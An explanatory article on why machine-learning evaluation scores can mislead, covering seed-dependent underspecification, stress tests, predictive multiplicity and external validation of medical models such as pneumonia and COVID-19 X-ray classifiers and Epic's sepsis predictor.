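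In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) audited classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, using 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a classifier built on one language model had an AUROC of 0.996. When each dataset in turn was excluded from training and used only for testing, the AUROC was 0.912. Across classifiers built on four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including adversarial training, reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap.

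## Identically trained models that behave differently

A neural network usually starts training with random internal numbers and processes the training examples in random order. A number called the *random seed* determines both, so changing only the seed produces a different model from the same code and data. These models usually have almost the same held-out score, but they can score very differently on other data.

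*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. If those models behave differently in deployment, the developer can't tell from the held-out scores which of them will work there.

They distinguish underspecification from a *structural* mismatch, where the best possible held-out score depends on a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and their judgment may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. In that case, a model has to use the ink to get the best held-out score, so every well-trained model will have the same fault when the ink is absent. If the procedure is only underspecified, a model without the fault could score just as well on held-out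 data, but training may return one that has it.

Retraining helps distinguish a structural mismatch from underspecification. If ten retrained models all fail in the same way, a mismatch is more likely, while widely varying results suggest underspecification. Retraining can still miss underspecification, though. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, shape and position predicted the answer equally well. If every retrained network happened to learn position, their results would not vary, even though a network that learned shape would have the same held-out score.

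### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard epidemic model. People are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β while everyone else is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. If S is the number of susceptible people in a population of N, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of:

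growth rate = β × S/N − 1/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the growth rate is β − 1/D. Case counts from this period reveal that difference but not β or D separately. Two quite different diseases can therefore produce the same early data:

| | Long infectious period | Short infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 a day | 0.7 a day |
| Days infectious, D | 10 | 2 |
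| Early growth rate | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Growth rate once 10% have caught it | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Most people infected at one time | 30% | 4.5% |
| People infected by the end | 94% | 51% |

At the peak, the share of people infected is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β × D is the number of people that one case infects at the start. R is 3 for the first disease and 1.4 for the other.

In D'Amour and colleagues' simulated epidemic, the forecast depended on where the fitting program started its search for D, the average time a patient remains infectious. One set of fitted values predicted that 4.5% of the population would be ill at once and another predicted 30%, a difference that matters to a hospital planner. If a forecaster held out every fifth day of the early data as a test, both sets would pass equally well. The simulated data came from exactly the kind of model they were fitting,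 so the wrong forecasts did not come from a wrong model of how the disease spreads. Real forecasters narrow the choice with outside evidence, such as patient studies that estimate D.

### Three kinds of stress test

A *stress test* probes a required behaviour that the ordinary held-out test does not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- A *stratified* test divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the model's performance on them.
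- A *shifted* test measures average performance on data that differ in a specific way, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera.
- A *contrastive* test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. For example, a model that rates how similar two sentences are should find "a doctor is walking" as close to "a woman is walking" as to "a man is walking".

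Contrastive tests can reveal faults that an average score hides. They often need no labels, because a tester only has to know that the change to the input shouldn't affect the answer.

### Retraining and testing again

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with small changes, usually a new random seed, and confirmed that the models' held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests and checked whether the results varied a lot, whether held-out scores predicted them, and whether the differences were more than noise.

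The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular task) on ImageNet 30 separate times. The shifted tests used ImageNet pictures artificially damaged at the most severe setting, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The spreads below are standard deviations between runs, in percentage points.

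| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 networks was over twenty times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such networks would differ by about 11 points on pixelated images but only half a point on the ordinary test.

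The pixelated images are an extreme case, since nobody would deploy a network that gets 80% of its images wrong. ObjectNet is closer to a change that might occur in deployment, and the ResNet-50 spread there was only about twice the spread on ordinary images of the same classes. All 50 networks did badly on ObjectNet, so the choice among them would hardly matter to a buyer.

These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues' models varied widely in ID accuracy, and those differences predicted large differences in OOD accuracy. When models differ by only a tenth of a point in ID accuracy, the line predicts almost no difference in OOD accuracy, so most of any difference between them is scatter around the line.

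In the genetic example, which has the most models, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 *genetic risk scores* to predict pressure inside the eye. These formulas add up the effects of many genetic variants, and each used a different selection of variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so the choice among them has little effect on a formula's accuracy in the original population.

All 1,000 formulas did about equally well on held-out data from British participants, but their accuracy varied much more among non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.20. Picking the formula that did best on British data would therefore have been only slightly better than picking one at random for non-British participants. The standard way of choosing variants did slightly better than random selection on the British data,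 but no better on the non-British data.

For language, the researchers pretrained BERT, a widely used text model, with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On the sentence-similarity task, all 100 models' scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The contrastive test measured how closely each model's associations between occupations and gender matched the actual share of women in each occupation, and this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a task that involved identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found nearly as wide a range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model.

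Held-out accuracy predicted the gender correlations poorly, but it was more useful for some other stress tests. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do better on text with spelling errors, with rank correlations of about 0.4. For most of the other stress tests on this task, the correlation was close to zero.

### The medical models

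The medical image experiments are closer to real deployments, but their evidence is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested the ten models on a camera type missing from the training data. The models' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set.

The new-camera test had 287 images, however, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, shows how much this matters. Retrained networks tend to change their answers on borderline images almost independently of one another, so their scores on a small test set vary even if the networks are equally good. For yes-or-no questions, when the networks really are equally good, the standard deviation between runs is about:

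√(error rate / 2n)

where n is the number of test images. With a 10% error rate, that is 1.3 points on 287 images and 0.4 on 3,712. The retinal study used AUROC instead of accuracy, but a small test set should have a similar effect on it. The researchers compared the two spreads and got a p-value of 0.007, though the comparison apparently did not subtract the extra variation that a small test set produces on its own.

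Their calibration results are more convincing. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that used predicted risks to decide whom to refer could therefore have referred different patients depending on which of the two models it used, even though they looked the same in testing.

The skin results are weaker still. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more within some skin types than on the whole test set. The researchers compared the variation within each of four skin types with the variation in random groups of the same size. Only one skin type had more variation than chance would easily explain, with a p-value of 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues call these results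 exploratory, and they are best treated as a reason to run a larger study.

They also retrained a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. Doctors diagnose the injury with blood tests, and the timing of a test can reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the 15 models did worse and their scores varied more. These alterations mostly changed the decisions of two models that differed only in their seed at different points in patients' records.

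### How much of the spread is real

Jordan also developed a way to subtract test-set noise from the measured spread. It works because noise in answers to separate images mostly cancels out, whereas a network that is really worse than average tends to make more mistakes throughout the test set. After this subtraction, the standard deviation in accuracy across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary images, 0.071 on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set, and 0.257 on a set of sketches.

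D'Amour and colleagues were right that retrained networks can perform equally well on familiar data and still differ on unfamiliar data. Most of the 0.11-point spread they measured on ordinary ImageNet was probably noise. The quarter-point spread on the sketches is still small in absolute terms, though Jordan estimates that 50 runs would typically include a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by over a point. He does not explain why retrained networks differ more on shifted data.

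Retraining repeatedly and keeping the model with the best held-out score is therefore often a waste of effort. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images in half, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean of all the networks on the other half. There are exceptions. When a large version of BERT was fine-tuned on a few thousand sentence pairs, some runs really were better than others, and held-out data could identify them.

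### Why WILDS showed little extra variation

Results from the WILDS benchmark seem to contradict D'Amour and colleagues. Koh and colleagues found that the standard deviation across training runs averaged 2.0 points on in-distribution data and 2.6 on out-of-distribution data. They tentatively suggest that the benchmark's design explains why the two figures are so close.

Most WILDS datasets have several training domains. A tumour classifier that relies on one hospital's stain colour will make mistakes at the other training hospitals, so training steers the network away from that shortcut. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, more varied data leave fewer models with near-perfect scores. Choosing settings on separate out-of-distribution (OOD) data may also help, because the team can discard a version that fails on that data before the final test.

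This explanation is plausible, but the averages combine very different datasets. On online comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 for the worst group, partly because that group is smaller. On the molecules, scores varied less OOD (0.3) than ID (0.9). On Camelyon17, the tumour images, the standard deviation was 5.2 points ID and 6.4 OOD. These two figures are similar largely because the ID scores varied so much, perhaps because choosing models by their OOD performance can make their ID performance more variable. These models therefore had different held-out scores, whereas underspecification concerns models whose held-out scores are equal.

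Camelyon17 remains one of the clearest cases of underspecification. Models trained on three hospitals and selected on a fourth still gave unreliable results at the fifth. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the variation between ten seeds as evidence of severe underspecification. Freezing one network's features and retraining only the final classifier, with a method that looks for different solutions, produced even more variation than retraining whole networks. The frozen network had extracted features that would have helped at the new hospital, but its original classifier did not use them.

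### Speech and language models

The largest recent effect in a practical system comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech model six times, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical weights, so the random seed affected only things like the order of the recordings. On held-out audiobooks, the six models' *word error rates* (roughly, the number of mistakes per hundred words) differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on audiobooks did worst.

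The seed also affected how well the models performed for different groups. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between runs. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A company that trained once and reported this interval would have greatly understated its uncertainty about the next version's error rate for those speakers.

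Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found an even larger relative effect in an artificial task. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned the models to work out angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the OOD test mixed the two groups. The typical model got 89% of held-out examples right, but OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by pretraining loss barely helped either, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best.

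Other language experiments found less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and concluded that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the effect of the seed depended heavily on the task. Across five runs, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but about 0.3 points on spotting duplicate questions. These are ordinary benchmark scores, so they don't measure how much the same models would vary after a shift.

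### Different answers for the same patient

Models can also be equally accurate on average but disagree about individual cases. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, yet two of them typically gave different answers for 51% of the photographs.

Disagreement between models with similar accuracy is called *predictive multiplicity*. Such models belong to a *Rashomon set*, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines as all models whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Suppose two yes-or-no models each misclassify 100 of 1,000 patients, so both are 90% accurate. If they misclassify the same 100, they always agree, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 200. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adds that explanations of these models' predictions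 often also conflict about which features mattered, so a plausible explanation from one model is weak evidence about another.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-image models, using 50 random seeds for each combination of dataset and network design. The share of test images on which the prediction depended on the seed ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. These were ordinary held-out images, so the disagreement did not require distribution shift.

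The 50% figure counts an image as affected if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the others, so two randomly chosen models would disagree much less often. The breast-ultrasound data had only 546 training images and 156 test images. Lockfisch and colleagues call nearly all of their models statistically indistinguishable, but with so few test images, a statistical test can miss even large differences in accuracy. Checking whether the models make mistakes on the same images is a more sensitive comparison and could distinguish many of them. For one set of abdominal-scan models, only 12% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images.

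A patient would have reason to object if a diagnosis depended on the random seed used in training. Variation between seeds also affects claims that one product is better than another, since a vendor's lead may come from a lucky run. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual sampling error, which increases the lead a medical-imaging model needs to justify a claim of superiority.

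### Ensembles, larger models and choosing a seed

One response is to combine several models into an *ensemble*. Lockfisch and colleagues had groups of two, five or ten models answer only when all of them agreed, and left the remaining images to a doctor. This made the answers more consistent for most datasets and more accurate on the images they covered. But all the models made the same mistake on some chest X-rays, and the doctor gets no warning when the models agree on a wrong answer. The tests didn't include a distribution shift, so they don't show whether agreement would still indicate a correct answer at a new hospital.

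D'Amour and colleagues tested ensembles under shift by averaging the predictions of their ResNet-50 networks. Averaging improved ordinary accuracy and helped on the stress tests, but on pixelated images the average of all 50 networks never beat the best single network. They conclude that picking the right model can work better than averaging, but a developer needs labelled examples of the shift to identify that model. Without them, averaging is a sensible way to avoid relying on a bad network.

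Larger pretrained models reduce the problem in some tests but not others. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every shifted test, and its spread on pixelated images was a third as large. Its spread was larger on the contrast test and on ObjectNet. The increase on the contrast test is mostly because ResNet-50's accuracies, near 9%, had less room to vary than BiT's, near 46%. On the probit scale from section 4, the two spreads are about equal. All the BiT models also shared one pretraining run, so the experiment does not measure variation from pretraining.

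Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a speech model four times as large. Three runs differed by 0.06 points on held-out audiobooks and by 2.66 on Common Voice, compared with 8.57 on Common Voice for the smaller model. Using three runs instead of six would typically shrink the range by only about a third, so the larger model probably did help, though three runs are too few to say by how much. Training on more data, including harder recordings, also reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers, but more passes through the same data did not. There is little comparable evidence for the largest language models because pretraining them repeatedly is so expensive.

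In Lockfisch and colleagues' experiments, larger networks gave more consistent answers only when they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, using a larger version of the same design raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed by 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, neither figure changed by more than 0.2 points, though 5% of the images switched between full agreement and disagreement.

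A developer can also train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test, but its advantage may not carry over to other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined *certified robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one tended to do well on the other. For networks trained on images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

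Adding a requirement during training is more direct, and it need not reduce held-out accuracy if the problem is underspecification. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time-of-day input from the kidney model, its held-out performance stayed the same. A hospital worried about changes in its blood-test schedule could therefore use the model without that input. This only works for weaknesses that someone has thought of, and others can still vary from one training run to the next. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat a stress-test result as evidence about one trained model, not the method that produced it. If a vendor retrains its product, even with the same code and data, a hospital that tested the old version needs to test the new one too.

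## Testing medical models at new hospitals

*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a different institution or period than its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and Indiana University's network 3,807. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

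The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but those differences are within the margin of error because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on both hospitals fell the most, from 0.931 on its pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana.

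### How recognizing the hospital raises a score

The pooled score of 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. The explanation is that the AUROC counts how many pairs of a pneumonia case and a non-case the model ranks correctly. Working back from the published figures, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the non-cases came from NIH. That gives three kinds of pair:

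- In about 74% of pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from NIH. A model that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right.
- In about 24%, both images are from the same hospital. Knowing the hospital doesn't help, so the model gets half of them right by guessing.
- In the remaining 2% or so, the pneumonia case is from NIH and the non-case is from Mount Sinai, and the model gets these wrong.

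The total is 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues checked this with a model that used each hospital's pneumonia rate and no X-rays, and its AUROC was 0.861.

The real network scored 0.931 overall despite its modest scores within each hospital, so it must have ranked about 99% of the first kind of pair correctly. But a doctor at Mount Sinai only compares Mount Sinai patients with each other, and for those comparisons the second hospital's data raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.805. The network's score in Indiana, 0.815, was no worse than its score at either training hospital, so the fall from 0.931 mostly reflects an inflated internal score.

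The network could easily have told the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the source of an X-ray, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals. Covering the marker would not have helped much, because in a typical NIH image, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

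To test whether networks exploit this, the researchers built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Overall, 5% of patients had pneumonia in every set, and only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
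| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the internal and external scores agreed. As the rates diverged, the internal score rose and the external score, from Indiana, fell. The fall suggests that relying on the hospital as a cue made the networks worse at finding pneumonia. The evidence for the fall is weaker because Indiana had only 39 cases, and the 95% intervals for the first and last Indiana scores both overlap the interval for equal rates.

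The problem remains even when a model is trained at a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatients and 32.8% of the emergency patients. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

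### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce. Many teams took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so a model could get a perfect score by recognizing which collection an image came from. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding. They reproduced this approach using 408 positive images, many cropped from scientific papers, and negative images from NIH. Their network did very well on held-out images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

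They then swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such clues by cropping each image to the lungs. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, they trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and images of other pneumonia from NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from new ones. That is worse than guessing, so some feature that indicated COVID-19 in the training images probably indicated other pneumonia in the new ones. When both kinds of training image came from the same Spanish regional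 health system, the AUROC was 0.96 on images from the training sources and 0.63 on images from new ones.

Further training on 80 images of each kind from new sources improved the first network's accuracy on images from those sources. But the new COVID-19 images all came from one source and the new pneumonia images from another, so the network may have just learned to recognize the two new sources.

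Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed this literature in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found 2,212 studies of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans, of which 62 passed screening for relevance and adequate documentation. They judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use. Of the 61 studies counted in their 2020 preprint, 16 used a pneumonia collection of children aged one to five for comparison, so their models could score well by telling adults from children. Only 13 reported external validation, and one of those had inadvertently used its training data for testing.

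The verdict is about the quality of the evidence, so some of the models might still have worked. Either way, they probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Intensive-care models

The X-ray studies examined models that were likely to fail. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It reviews 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of models that use routine hospital records to warn of death, sepsis, kidney injury and other deterioration. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) tested a model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, though the share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022.

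Among the 82 studies that reported AUROCs, the average change at the new hospital was −0.037 (95% interval −0.052 to −0.027). A drop of that size would remove about a tenth of the advantage over guessing for a model that starts at 0.85. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The averaging method gives little weight to extreme results, which were mostly losses, so a plain average would probably show a larger loss.

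Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of publication bias, which would arise if researchers left disappointing external results unpublished. This is only mildly reassuring, because another 488 studies had no external test. Researchers who plan an external test may build sturdier models from the start, and the reviewers acknowledge that the loss among the untested models could be larger. On the other hand, when a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one with the best internal score. Some of those scores will have been high by luck, which would slightly exaggerate the average loss.

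The data also come from very few places. Two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appear in 70 of the 84 validated studies, and 36 studies used nothing else. MIMIC covers a single hospital. The studies therefore amount to far fewer than 84 independent tests, and their average mainly reflects how well models transfer between these two datasets. It is weak evidence of how models would perform at a hospital in Germany or India, where patients, treatments and record-keeping may differ much more.

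### Patients, labels or the model

A lower AUROC at a new hospital doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of dying and the other half a 90% risk, and a model predicts these risks exactly. Its AUROC is 0.90. At another hospital, the risks are 30% and 70%, and the model again predicts them exactly. Its AUROC there is only 0.70, because the patients' risks are more alike, which makes the patients harder to rank.

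Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) explain how to separate this effect from a fault in the model in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. They compare the observed AUROC with two benchmarks:

- For the *expected* AUROC, analysts assume that the model's predicted risks for the new patients are right. They simulate who would fall ill at those risks, many times over, and calculate the AUROC from the simulated outcomes.
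- For the *refitted* AUROC, they keep the model's inputs but re-estimate the weight on each one from the new hospital's data. This shows roughly how well a model of that kind could do there.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and pupil response. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the study that supplied its training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 others. Three of those show how the benchmarks help:

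| Study | Observed | Expected | Refitted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Patients are more alike; the model is sound |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | The model's weights are wrong for these patients |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | The weights are wrong, although the score did not fall |

A team looking only at the observed scores would have worried least about HIT I, despite the model's problems there, and most about SLIN, where the model was fine.

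These benchmarks can't identify a problem with the labels. If one hospital records a diagnosis carelessly, even a model refitted there will score poorly, just as it would if the patients were harder to classify. Labels also differed in the pneumonia study, because the software that labeled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

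To check for a label problem, researchers usually relabel some cases. The positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' training data often came from published papers, which tend to show visible disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive could have had normal X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

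A model's performance can also drop because its original test score was lucky. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) investigated a COVID-19 model whose AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same hospital. Age, sex, vaccination, disease severity and equipment did not explain the drop. The researchers then retrained the model on 200 random resamples of the original training data. The new versions averaged 0.71 on the original test set, where none reached 0.76, and 0.66 on the second set.

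Each resample leaves out about a third of the patients, which alone could lower the scores. But the score on the second set barely changed, so the original 0.76 was probably lucky, and roughly half of the apparent drop came from that luck.

### When the score holds

Some models do just as well at new hospitals. In *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used age and eight blood-clotting measurements to identify patients with heart valve disease or a lung infection. The AUROCs were 0.950 for valve disease and 0.802 for lung infection when the training and test data came from the same hospitals, and 0.949 and 0.830 when the researchers trained on data from eight Chinese hospitals and tested on data from two others.

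Several features of the study made this easier. Every hospital used the same model of blood analyser, so the measurements were comparable. The model used nine numbers instead of the thousands of pixels in an X-ray, which offered few clues to which hospital a patient came from, and it was trained on data from eight hospitals. But the test was small. The two new hospitals held about a tenth of the data, or roughly 85 patients for valve disease, so a modest drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

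The valve disease result may also depend on treatment. The most useful measurement was a clotting time that is high in these patients partly because many take blood thinners. A model that detects blood thinners would pass a test at any hospital that prescribes them, but it would do little to help find undiagnosed patients.

The chest tubes from an earlier section show how far such a shortcut can travel. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks to find collapsed lungs in one public X-ray collection and also tested them on NIH images:

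| Patients with a collapsed lung | Original collection | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All had a chest tube | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None had a chest tube | 0.77 | 0.66 |

An external test on treated patients would have shown an AUROC loss of about 0.04, but the loss was about 0.11 among untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### Small average losses and dramatic failures

Scores fell by an average of 0.037 in intensive care, but from 1.00 to 0.38 on COVID-19 X-rays. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers assembled their data. In the COVID-19 studies, the sick and healthy people came from different places, so a model could get a perfect internal score just by recognizing the place. Intensive-care datasets usually take both groups from the same hospital. A model can still pick up local habits there, but they improve its internal score much less. A buyer can check for this problem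 before running any test by asking the vendor where the positive and negative cases came from.

The average is also a poor guide to how the one model a hospital installs will perform, because results vary widely. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of radiology models, compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), average sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of another external study would fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99.

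Finally, the AUROC can make a serious drop in performance look small. Rockenschaub and colleagues point to a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis, in which the entries' AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organizers also scored how useful the alarms were, based partly on their timing. By that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than having no predictions.

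## A sepsis predictor in live use at many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of patient-record software, released a model to warn of sepsis before it begins. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the record system and scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, and several later checked its scores against their own patients' records.

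### Version 1

Epic built the first version of its sepsis predictor using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

The first widely noticed outside test was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model's AUROC there was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

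A fall of 0.13 to 0.20 is several times the average loss of 0.037 among the intensive-care models in the previous section. Later studies found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The sites are not fully independent, because nine belong to one hospital network and the other two are Michigan cohorts from overlapping years.

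Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that within the network, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two hospitals with rates below 5%. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

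### Predictors that record doctors' decisions

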